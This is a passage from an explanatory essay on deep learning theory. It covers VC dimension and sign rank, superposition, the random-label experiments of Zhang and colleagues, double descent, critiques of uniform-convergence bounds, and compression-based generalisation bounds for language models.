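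A small VC dimension also doesn't guarantee that a narrow layer is enough. In a finite projective plane, a system of points and lines, any two points share exactly one line and any two lines share exactly one point. One such plane has 10,303 points and 10,303 lines. If each feature is "this point is on line i", the features have a VC dimension of 2, because the lines can pick out every subset of any two points, but there are no three points for which they can pick out every subset. A bound in Alon and colleagues' paper implies that a layer needs at least 10 neurons for thresholds to read all these features, whereas two neurons are enough for any number of circle features.

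Other tables with VC dimension 2 require even more width. For N features and N inputs, the required width is at most of order √N, and for some tables it is within a logarithmic factor of that bound. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (2026) proves a similar gap for an approximate version of sign rank. So VC dimension is a poor guide to the width a set of features needs, even when the VC dimension is low.

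### Which intuitions superposition overturns

Superposition refutes two common ideas about capacity, neither of which comes from VC theory. The first is that each neuron represents one feature. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features share neurons because sharing lowers the error.

The other is that the number of concepts in a layer cannot exceed its width. Olah illustrated it with word embeddings of 500 dimensions. If every concept needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, the embeddings could represent only 500 concepts, and grammatical categories such as "plural" and "verb" would use up many of those directions, perhaps leaving none for Italy. Yet models evidently represent Italy, Japan and many other things.

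The width limit is correct for linear models, such as the toy model without a ReLU, which is presumably why it seemed natural. It doesn't apply to the circle features when they are read with a threshold. The table of N features has rank N, so a linear map would need about N dimensions to reproduce every entry exactly. A threshold only has to put each reading on the correct side, and two dimensions are enough for that. Rank and sign rank can therefore differ by any amount, and a count of concepts based on rank can be far too low.

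VC theory counts the labellings a network can produce and makes no assumption about how many concepts each neuron represents. It therefore already allows for the overlapping directions that later surprised people who studied neurons one at a time.

### Where VC bounds are too generous

For trained networks, the bounds tend to be too high. One reason is that VC dimension measures how many inputs a network can label in every possible way when the inputs are chosen to make this easiest. Real data have one labelling, usually a fairly regular one, and a network that fits it may be unable to fit most others after the same amount of training.

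The other reason is that the bounds in the second section assume exact real numbers. For the example network with 100 million parameters, 16-bit storage gave a limit about eleven times lower, and trained networks store even less. The evidence on storage therefore suggests that a more realistic figure for this network would be lower than the VC bound.

The networks that come closest to the bounds don't use superposition. Bartlett and colleagues' bit-extraction networks look up labels in the digits of their weights. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes these networks as having no meaningful features, unless every combination of digits counts as one, and as probably too contrived for training to find. A network can thus have a very large VC dimension without anything an interpretability researcher would call a feature. Conversely, the two neurons in the circle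 example can hold any number of features, although the lines used to read them have a VC dimension of only 3.

### Are language models under-parameterised?

Bricken's claim does not depend on VC bounds being wrong, because a network may satisfy every bound and still have too few parameters for its task. But superposition is only weak evidence for the claim.

Much of that evidence consists of neurons that respond to unrelated things. Such neurons are common. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the language model GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. But some of the apparent mixing comes from how researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons on words with several senses. Among neurons that standard scores flagged as polysemantic, about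 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated the same neuron shared a word form and did not involve genuinely different concepts.

Bricken and Olah also pointed to sparse autoencoders, which extract much cleaner features than single neurons do. Olah called this "some non-trivial validation" of superposition. This is some support, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that such methods can find interpretable features even without superposition.

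A neuron can also come to represent several features when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. They trained a version of the toy model with at least as many neurons as features and a penalty that favours sparse activations. The penalty concentrates each feature on one neuron, usually the one that happened to respond to it most strongly before training.

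With m neurons, two given features start out strongest on the same neuron with probability 1/m. In half of these cases they have opposite signs, and the ReLU then removes the interference, so training doesn't separate them. Since d features form about d²/2 pairs, roughly d²/(4m) neurons end up shared. With 256 features, the formula predicts 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and still 4 in a layer of 4,096. The experiments matched it fairly well, but they presented only one feature at a time. Features that sometimes occur together would cancel on a shared neuron, and training would tend to separate them, so the effect may be weaker on realistic data. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the neurons can cause the same kind of sharing.

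This result supports Butterworth's warning against inferring a shortage of parameters from polysemantic neurons. Lecomte and colleagues provide stronger evidence than his short note, which relies on one toy example, because they describe a specific mechanism and test its predictions.

Lucius Bushnaq replied to Butterworth that superposition and polysemanticity are different. This is a fair objection to any argument that relies only on shared neurons, but it does not fully answer Lecomte and colleagues. Two features with opposite signs on one neuron point in opposite directions, which is the greatest possible overlap, and a ReLU decoder recovers both as long as they don't occur together. They therefore meet both conditions in Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition, even though the layer has spare neurons. So even overlapping directions do not prove that a network has too few neurons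 to give each feature its own.

If superposition reliably signalled a shortage of capacity, it should increase as capacity becomes tighter. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a measure of how many "virtual neurons" a layer simulates. They trained a sparse autoencoder, calculated each unit's share of the total activation, and took the exponential of the entropy of these shares. Four units with equal shares count as four virtual neurons. If one unit has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, the count is about 2.6. A layer with more virtual neurons than real ones is in superposition by this measure.

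A shortage of capacity alone does not explain the results. When Bereska and colleagues compressed networks trained on algorithmic tasks, the number of virtual neurons did not rise above the number of real ones, probably because the inputs were not sparse. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and seems to limit capacity, reduced the number of virtual neurons. Training on inputs altered to fool the network increased the number if the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, but reduced it if capacity was scarce. The measure is indirect, since it depends on the autoencoder and gives little weight to rarely active features, but in toy models with known features its correlation with the true amount of superposition was 0.94.

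Finding more recoverable features than the network's width would be better evidence, but it would not show that the network has more features than parameters. To hold 1,000 features on a circle, a network with two neurons needs two weights per input to place the inputs, and two weights and a bias per feature to read them. It therefore uses 5,000 parameters for 1,000 features, even though it holds 500 features per neuron. Like the toy models, the circle does not support Bricken's description of models that store more features than they have parameters.

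Bricken's conclusion may still be right for a different reason. He acknowledged in the interview that people usually describe deep networks as over-parameterised, but he was judging them against the complexity of their task. In bits, a model with a billion parameters can store 3.6 × 10⁹ at 3.6 bits per parameter. Suppose it trains on a trillion tokens, each containing just one bit that no general rule could predict. The text then contains 10¹² such bits, almost 280 times what the model can store. Under those assumptions, the model has far too few parameters to memorise its training text, and this would be equally true if every neuron represented exactly one feature.

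## Does VC dimension predict how well a network generalises?

VC dimension correctly predicts how many examples a learner needs when the data may come from any source. It also sets a minimum on the number of parameters a network needs to fit arbitrary labels, which for a ReLU network is about √N for N examples. But it predicts the generalisation gap of networks trained on real data very poorly.

### What a worst-case guarantee covers

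A learner needs on the order of v/ε² examples to come within ε of the best rule in a class with VC dimension v. Yang and colleagues describe VC dimension as a tight measure of this number, because every learning method needs roughly that many examples on at least some distribution.

Suppose a class of functions shatters v points, meaning it can produce every labelling of them. Let the data consist of only these points, all equally likely, with each point's label fixed in advance by a coin flip. Some function in the class then labels every point correctly. But a learner given v/2 examples gets at most half of the labels and can only guess the rest, so on average it gets at least a quarter of new examples wrong. No learning method can avoid this, because the labels it was given carry no information about the others.

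Photographs differ from coin flips because similar photographs usually have the same label. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, stress that a finite VC dimension is necessary for a guarantee of good generalisation but not for good generalisation itself. No theorem rules out that a class with an enormous VC dimension does well on photographs, even if it fails on coin flips.

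### The bound for an image classifier

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 parameters, on CIFAR-10. This standard dataset has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks.

To apply the yes/no theory, suppose the network only has to decide whether an image shows an animal. Suppose also that its VC dimension equals its number of parameters, although a deep ReLU network can exceed that. Ignoring constants, the bound on the gap is

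$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{1{,}649{,}402}{50{,}000}}\approx 5.7,$$

or 570 percentage points. The inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis gives 333 points. Since v is larger than 2N, the growth function G(2N) is 2^(2N), and the inequality gives no guarantee unless ε is above √(16 ln 2) = 3.33. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so both bounds are vacuous, meaning too weak to tell us anything.

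Under the first formula, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points requires 165 million images, 3,300 times as many as CIFAR-10 has. With only 50,000 images, the VC dimension can be at most 500. Even a single threshold unit exceeds that limit. Zhang and colleagues cropped the images to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, so a unit that takes every pixel value as input has 2,353 parameters and a VC dimension of the same size.

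The trained network classified every training image and 86% of new images correctly, without any of the usual measures against overfitting. Its accuracy on the full ten-class task was therefore about 14 percentage points higher on training images than on new ones.

### Networks that fit random labels

A bound that is far too high can still be useful for comparing networks, if those with higher bounds also have larger gaps between training and test error. Zhang and colleagues examined the more basic question of whether the gap depends on the network at all. They replaced every training image's label with a random one and retrained the same networks with the same settings.

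| Network | Parameters | Gap with true labels | Gap with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14 points | 90 points |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 24 points | 90 points |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 48 points | 90 points |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 49 points | 89 points |

Every network fitted at least 99% of the random labels. On new images they did no better than chance, since the labels had no pattern to learn. Training took only a small multiple of the usual time. The networks also fitted images of random noise, and they started to fit those sooner than real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another.

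The researchers repeated the test on ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. The full-sized Inception V3 reached 95.2% accuracy on random training labels, although they had not adjusted the training settings for random labels.

The CIFAR-10 result is unremarkable in terms of storage. The 50,000 random labels contain about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per parameter of the small Inception, and trained transformers have stored far more per parameter. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2N + n weights can fit any labels on N inputs of n coordinates. For these images, that is 102,352 weights, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception has.

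The construction projects the inputs onto a line, so that they become N different numbers, and places the threshold of one ReLU just below each number. At the smallest number only the first ReLU is active, at the next only the first two, and so on. One can then choose the output weights in order, so that each weight corrects the output for one more example without changing the outputs for earlier examples.

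Replacing the true labels with random ones raised the small Inception's gap between training and test accuracy from 14 points to 90. The architecture, the number of examples, the images and the training method stayed the same. A bound that depends only on these things has to hold in both cases, so it can't be lower than 90 points. VC dimension, parameter counts and every other measure that depends only on the class of functions therefore can't explain why the gap was only 14 points with the true labels.

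It also rules out two more refined measures. Rademacher complexity measures how well, on average, the best function in the class can match random yes/no labels on the actual training inputs. It would be close to its maximum of 1 here. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change the result of training, but it is defined for the worst possible labels, so it is the same for true labels as for random ones.

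Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the same training procedure found functions that fit random labels, so the part of the class that training can reach is also very large. This rules out the answer that training reaches only a small, low-capacity part of the class.

Nor did the usual precautions against overfitting explain the small gap. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and random cropping of the images together raised the small Inception's accuracy on new images only from 86% to 89%. On ImageNet the precautions mattered more, raising accuracy from 60% to 78%, but guessing would give 0.1%. With weight decay and dropout switched on, Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random labels. (AlexNet was an exception, as it failed to fit random labels with weight decay.)

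The table also shows that parameter counts are no use for ranking these networks. The network with the most parameters has a gap of 48 points, more than three times the small Inception's.

### Double descent

Classical theory suggests that error on new data should fall and then rise as a model grows, because a model that is too small misses real patterns and one that is too large also fits the noise in its training data. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and three colleagues reported that the error often falls again if the model keeps growing, and they called the whole curve double descent. The error peaks near the point where the model is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces the effect back at least to work by Manfred Opper and others in 1989.

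Even in linear regression, the error caused by noisy labels can rise and then fall as the number of weights grows. Suppose each of N = 100 examples has an input with W independent coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a label equal to a weighted sum of those coordinates plus noise with variance 1. Least squares fits the W weights, using the set with the smallest sum of squares if several fit perfectly. The noise then adds an expected squared error on new data of W/(N − W − 1) if W is below N − 1, and N/(W − N − 1) if W is above N + 1.

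| Parameters, W | Error caused by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With 100 parameters, only one set of weights fits the data, and those weights usually have to be very large to reproduce the noise exactly. With 1,000 parameters, infinitely many sets fit. The set with the smallest weights spreads the noise over so many parameters that it hardly affects predictions on new inputs.

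The table leaves out the error that arises when W is larger than N because the smallest solution misses part of the real pattern. With 1,000 equally strong coordinates, it leaves 90% of the pattern's variance unexplained. More parameters therefore help only if the pattern lies mostly in a few strong directions, with many weak ones to absorb the noise. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions of this kind under which the error falls to the unavoidable noise level, even though the model fits every noisy label.

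The VC dimension of a linear classifier is W + 1, so it keeps rising after the error has started to fall. The bound still holds, since it is only an upper limit, but it matches only the first half of the curve. The size of the weights predicts the error better in this example, but Zhang and colleagues warned against relying on it. When they preprocessed images of handwritten digits before fitting a model of this type, the norm of the weights rose from about 220 to 390, while the error on new images fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

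Some researchers also dispute how general double descent is. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes later work in which the curve can have any number of peaks, depending on the data and the learning method. In 2023, Alicia Curth and others argued that a better measure of capacity restores the classical single dip for some of the methods that Belkin and colleagues tested, such as decision trees. Their argument did not cover deep networks.

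### Storing examples or features

Double descent can also occur when a model stays the same size and its training set grows. In an Anthropic study, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) connect this to superposition. They trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on small datasets instead of an unlimited supply of examples.

Each example had 10,000 features, each zero with probability 0.999, so about ten were typically active. The layer had a width of only 2, so everything it stored could be plotted.

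With few training examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the examples' activation vectors formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The model had stored the examples themselves. This is the circle arrangement from the previous section, and it arose from training alone.

With many examples, the model stored five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignored the others. This solution generalises as far as two dimensions allow, because the same features occur in new examples. Between the two regimes, the arrangement was hard to interpret, and adding training examples raised the error on new data before lowering it.

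Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the study, investigated what determines where the change occurs. Changing how often features occur moved that point, but strengthening weight decay did not. Models of width 2 began to store general features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data, which takes about 10,000 examples if each feature is active once in 1,000. The original study found the change at 5,000 examples and Jermyn's replication at 20,000, and neither side could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student, found the same pattern with a tenth as many features.

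Jermyn also repeated one example. When it appeared five times in a dataset of 30,000, the model represented it at one of the pentagon's five corners, in place of a general feature.

The model has 30,000 parameters at every dataset size, so its VC dimension stays the same. Whether it memorises or generalises depends on how often the same features recur in the data. VC dimension does not reflect this because it depends only on the functions the model can compute. Henighan and colleagues call their account of overfitting naive, and it is still unclear how far it applies to large networks.

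### Bounds restricted to what training finds

After 2016, many theorists tried to save the classical approach by basing bounds on properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights or how far they had moved during training. Networks trained on true labels tend to score better on these measures than networks trained on random ones, so such bounds can escape the objection of Zhang and colleagues. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) raised two problems with these bounds.

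The first came from experiments on handwritten digits with a five-layer network. As the number of training examples N grew, the network's error on new data fell roughly like N^(−0.43), but the bounds tested rose at least as fast as N^0.68. The weights moved further when there was more data to fit, and this raised the bounds by more than the extra examples lowered them. The older VC bounds do fall as N grows.

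The other problem is that all of these bounds, like the VC bound, rely on uniform convergence, which means limiting the gap between training error and error on new data for every function in a class at once. Removing functions that training would never choose can improve such a bound. But Nagarajan and Kolter proved that the bound can still be vacuous when this is taken as far as possible. In the case they constructed, they kept only functions that the training method actually produces on typical datasets, all of which had almost no error on new data.

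Their example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that carry a signal about the label and D coordinates of random noise, where D is much larger than N. After its single training step, the classifier's weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. The classifier has learned the signal but also stored the noise of every training example. The table gives the approximate score in favour of the correct label, which must be positive for the classifier to be right.

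| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | close to 0 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The noise of a new example is almost perpendicular to the stored noise. If D is 1,000 times N, the new noise typically changes the score by about 1, so the classifier is nearly always right. But if someone multiplies the noise in every training example by −1, the classifier gets all of them wrong.

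The reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric around zero. A uniform bound may exclude a small share of unlucky datasets, say a quarter, but it has to exclude the same ones for every function. Excluding at least one dataset from every such pair would mean excluding at least half of all datasets, so the bound must still cover both datasets in some pair. It therefore has to hold for a classifier with almost no error on new data and 100% error on the reversed dataset, so it cannot be much below 100%.

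Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Error on new points fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all of them wrong. They conjectured that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale, which is why the networks generalise, but that have many small irregularities around the training points.

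Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledged that their result doesn't cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. It also applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between error on the dataset and error on new data in either direction. In their example, the error on the dataset is high and the error on new data is low, the reverse of overfitting, so the result might not apply to a bound that only ruled out overfitting. But they showed that it does apply to existing PAC-Bayes bounds, which people usually present as one-sided.

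### Three replies

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) proposes applying uniform convergence to a stand-in for the trained model. In linear regression, the stand-in is the model that the same method would learn from labels without noise. It belongs to a class for which uniform convergence works, and a separate argument limits how much worse the trained model can be than the stand-in.

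Nagarajan and Kolter had partly anticipated this. Deleting the noise weights from their classifier gives one with a good bound, but they did not think this would fully explain why the original works. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that results of this kind depend on a stand-in classifier or a restricted setting. Negrea and colleagues partly accept this, since their method separates the part of generalisation that uniform convergence explains from the part it doesn't.

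Koehler and colleagues took a different route and considered only models that fit the given dataset perfectly. The reversed dataset is then harmless, because the classifier gets it entirely wrong and drops out of the comparison. For linear regression with normally distributed inputs, they proved that every perfectly fitting model whose weights have length at most B has an expected squared error of at most about

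$$\frac{B^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}{N},$$

where 𝔼‖x‖² is the average squared length of an input. Under their conditions, fitting noise of variance σ² takes weights of length about σ√(N/𝔼‖x‖²). Substituting this for B gives an error of σ², which no method can beat. Uniform convergence therefore explains this case almost exactly, and Koehler and colleagues note that the restriction to perfect fits was already standard for noiseless data in the 1980s. Their proof does not extend to deep networks.

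*Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann, 2021) shows that a larger bias on the output, or enough training data, removes the failure on the two spheres. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying its input by 1.1 multiplies its output by 1.1 and leaves the sign unchanged, so it gives a point and its counterpart on the other sphere the same label, although their correct labels differ. The network needs biases to tell the spheres apart. This makes the spheres weak evidence about ordinary data, but it doesn't affect the proof for the linear classifier.

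### Refuted or misapplied?

Two posts published on the forum LessWrong in April 2026 treat these results as the end of a research programme. The first, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) also released as audio, is about Zhang and colleagues. Its sequel, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, is about Nagarajan and Kolter. The author uses "deep learning theory" narrowly, to mean attempts to explain how networks behave in practice by deriving generalisation bounds from statistical learning theory. The author thinks that a successful explanation would have to depend much more closely on the data and the training method, instead of covering the worst case over a whole class, and that nobody has yet found one.

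*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, when a model has far more capacity than data, no bound calculated only from the training set and the learned function can be close to the true error for all learning methods and all distributions. A bound that is reliably close therefore requires some assumption about the method or the data.

Other kinds of theory are unaffected. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory is emerging that describes a network's training process, internal representations and final weights as well as its performance.

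Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, thinks people applied the wrong part of the old theory. He agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot explain these results, but writes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". His alternative is what he calls a soft inductive bias, in which a learner prefers simple functions to complicated ones that fit equally well, but doesn't exclude any.

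Wilson's main example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a heavier penalty on higher powers. If the data lie on a straight line, it learns a straight line. If they are pure noise, it uses the higher powers to fit them perfectly. It can therefore fit anything and still generalise when there is a simple pattern. Wilson also reproduced the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly random labels using a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, so the behaviour that surprised people in 2016 is not specific to neural networks.

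Some bounds from the 1980s and 1990s express this preference mathematically, because they depend on how briefly one can describe the learned function rather than on the size of the class. They can give usable numbers for compressible networks, as the next section shows. Wilson's position connects here with that of Nagarajan and Kolter, who observed that the strongest bounds available in 2019 applied to compressed or otherwise modified networks. Compression may remove the small irregularities that make uniform convergence bounds fail. As with Negrea and colleagues' stand-ins, it is unclear whether a bound on the compressed network also explains the original.

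Teaching has moved in a similar direction. Tang's (2026) Edinburgh lecture slides, *Machine Learning*, still teach students to balance training error against capacity, but they list the norm of the weights and the number of training steps as capacities to control, along with the size of the hypothesis class.

Sterkenburg and colleagues agree with Wilson that the classical theorems are still true and that their conditions don't hold for these networks. But they object to his use of simplicity. In VC theory, simplicity is a property of a class of functions, and a theorem connects it to generalisation whatever the data are. Wilson instead measures the simplicity of a single function, which depends on the description language. The bounds he cites are tight only if functions with short descriptions fit the data. They argue that calling this Occam's razor presents an assumption about the world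 as a general principle.

Wilson does state the assumption. He cites evidence that both real data and large networks are biased towards functions with short descriptions, and he considers it an open question why this bias seems stronger in larger networks. The objection still seems right about what the theory proves by itself. But some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because changing only the labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiments widened the generalisation gap from 14 points to 90.

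## Do other capacity measures predict better?

Because the random-label experiments rule out explanations based on the architecture alone, researchers have proposed dozens of measures that depend on the data or the trained network. Most are based on the size of the weights, the length of a description of the learned function, or the effective number of parameters.

### Weight size and margins

In 1998 Peter Bartlett, later a co-author of the ReLU bounds in the second section, proved that the size of a network's weights can matter more than their number. He considered networks with one hidden layer of sigmoids in which the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most A. With n input coordinates and N examples, the error rate on new data exceeds a strict form of training error by at most the order of

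$$A^3\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{N}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The strict form also penalises examples that the network gets right by only a small margin. The number of neurons doesn't appear in the expression. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 2,352 values each, it comes to about 10 percentage points if A = 2. If A = 10 it is 1,250 points, so the bound is useful only for small weights.

A single linear unit shows why margins can replace parameter counts as a measure of capacity. Suppose its inputs and weight vector have length at most 1, and it must produce every labelling of N inputs with a margin of at least γ. For every choice of signs s_i = ±1, some weight vector w must satisfy s_i(w · x_i) ≥ γ for all N inputs. Adding these inequalities shows that the signed sum of the inputs must have length at least Nγ. But if the signs are random, the cross terms in the squared length of this sum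 cancel on average, so some choice of signs gives a sum no longer than √N. Therefore Nγ ≤ √N, and N is at most 1/γ². With a margin of 0.1, the unit can produce every labelling of at most 100 inputs, even if it has a million weights and a VC dimension of about a million.

For deep networks, a common measure is the spectral norm product. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, and the measure multiplies these factors over all layers. Another is the path norm. To compute it, one multiplies the weights along each path from input to output, squares these products, adds them up and takes the square root. For the network w₃ReLU(w₁x) + w₄ReLU(w₂x) from the second section, the path norm is √((w₁w₃)² + (w₂w₄)²).

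The length of the whole weight vector is simpler than the path norm but less reliable. If all four weights are 1, the length is 2. Multiplying w₁ by 100 and dividing w₃ by 100 leaves the function unchanged and the path norm at √2, but raises the length to about 100.

Poggio (2026) argues in *A Perspective* that such bounds become much tighter when they account for sparse connections. He says every efficiently computable function is a composition of functions that each take only a few variables, so a sparsely connected deep network can approximate it. This explanation seems too general, because a lookup table of random labels is also efficiently computable.

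### Description length

If a learned function has a short description, it cannot contain much information about accidents of the training data. Suppose a code agreed in advance describes the function in B bits, and no codeword is the beginning of another. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rates satisfy

$$\text{error on new data}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

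For one function fixed in advance, the probability of a gap larger than ε is at most e^(−2Nε²). The proof assigns each function a failure probability of δ/2^B, which is smaller for functions with longer descriptions. For codes of this kind, the failure probabilities add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2Nε²) equal to δ/2^B gives the formula.

The small Inception network in the previous section has 1,649,402 parameters. With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, the bound on the gap depends on the network's description length as follows.

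| Description | Bits, B | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits for every parameter | 52,780,864 | 1,913 points |
| 1 bit for every parameter | 1,649,402 | 338 points |
| A list of 50,000 random labels | 166,096 | 107 points |
| A much shorter code | 10,000 | 26 points |
| A code of about 180 bytes | 1,438 | 10 points |

The third row shows why random labels don't undermine this approach. A function that fits nearly all of them usually has no description much shorter than the list of labels itself, so the formula correctly gives no useful guarantee. When the labels are true, a function that fits them may have a much shorter description, but someone still has to find that description.

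PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this idea to a random choice of weights. They use a prior distribution over weights, fixed before seeing the data, and a posterior distribution, chosen afterwards. The bound replaces B ln 2 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the posterior departs from the prior, plus a small logarithmic term. If both distributions are normal with standard deviation σ in every direction, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². If the network can tolerate twice as much noise in its weights, the divergence therefore falls to a quarter. This connects PAC-Bayes bounds to sharpness, which measures how quickly the training loss rises when the weights change.

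Such bounds were the first to give usable numbers for neural networks. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained one in 2017 for a three-layer network with random weights, trained on handwritten digits. Zhou and colleagues later used standard compression methods to obtain one for a network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. Lotfi and colleagues tightened such bounds in 2022 by training in a small subspace of the parameters and then rounding the result, according to *Bound to Disagree* (2026).

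A numerically tight bound doesn't necessarily explain why a network generalizes. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, split the 2022 bounds into their parts and found that most of the total came from the compressed network's training error, which rose towards its test error as the dataset grew. The complexity term stayed almost flat. The bound was close to the true error partly because compression made the network fit its training data badly, whereas the original network could fit the data almost perfectly.

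### Guarantees for language models

Language models need a different version of the bound because successive tokens aren't independent. The first bounds for them, by Lotfi and colleagues, treated each document as one example. But models can have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so this approach required compressing the models by a factor of more than 100, which left them performing poorly.

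Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, count tokens instead. Their bound concerns what would happen if one kept each training context and drew its next token again. For W parameters rounded to b bits each, N training tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it is approximately

$$\text{gap}\le c\ln V+(s+\sqrt2)\sqrt c+q,\qquad c=\frac{W}{N}\,b\ln 2,$$

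where s measures how much the loss varies between tokens and q is the loss caused by rounding. The term with √2 is the price of mixing the model's predictions with a little uniform guessing, so that no single token can cause an unlimited loss.

Finzi and colleagues give a typical case with 20 tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, for which c is about 1/9. The four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 1.8 nats per token. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound guarantees a loss below 3.8, compared with about 11 for uniform guessing. The model typically assigns 14% probability to the correct token in training, and the bound guarantees about 2% on redrawn tokens, compared with 0.002% for guessing.

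They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open language models, but left out the largest model because rounding damaged it. The bound improved with scale, mainly because the training loss fell, though s and q also shrank. The terms that depend only on c made up most of the gap and stayed constant, because all these models had about 20 tokens and 4 bits per parameter. Shrinking these terms requires a code that uses fewer bits per parameter as models grow.

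*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents such a code, which describes how to train a model rather than listing its weights. A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of a "student" model, and the sender also has a "teacher" trained on real data. The sender and receiver then repeat three steps.

1. The student generates numbered candidate batches of text from a random seed that both sides share.
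2. The teacher's probabilities determine which candidate the sender picks, so that the chosen text has the same distribution as text from the teacher. The sender records only its number.
3. The receiver regenerates that candidate from the seed, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.

The number takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. If the two models agree, almost any candidate will do, so the message is very short. The total code length therefore measures what the student still has to learn, and random details of the training text add to it only if the teacher has memorised them.

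For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter, and less in larger models. At 1 bit, the formula above gives a gap of about 0.7 nats. For models with up to billions of parameters, the resulting guarantees are tighter than those from a hypothetical 4-bit rounding that loses no accuracy. At a fixed loss, larger models also had shorter codes, even with a hundred times more parameters, which is the reverse of how a parameter count would rank them.

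The code also gets longer when a model memorises its training data. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but the code grew so quickly that the guarantee was best after about one pass through the data.

However, the guarantee covers only the student, not the original trained model. Computing the code length requires running the whole training process, and sending a model this way could take impractically long. The code also never gets shorter, even if the student forgets what it learned earlier, so it may still greatly overstate the information in the final model.

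*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases a bound on representing a model's activations with P features chosen from a dictionary of d. It replaces B ln 2 with P ln(ed/P), an upper bound on the logarithm of the number of ways to choose those features. For 1,000 features out of 100,000, this is about 5,600 nats. With a million examples, the main complexity term is then about 5% of the largest possible loss. Other terms account for the error from replacing the activations with this representation and for inputs that need features outside the chosen P.

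This bound connects generalisation to a count of features, but its complexity term covers only the choice of features. The argument requires the model and the dictionary to be fixed without using the N examples. The bound therefore seems closer to a test of a finished model on fresh data than to an explanation of why the trained model generalises.

### The local learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the parameter count W with an effective count, 2λ. Here λ, the learning coefficient, describes how quickly the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε does. Apart from logarithmic factors, this volume falls like ε^λ. If every parameter matters independently, 2λ equals W. In neural networks, many settings compute the same function, so 2λ can be much smaller.

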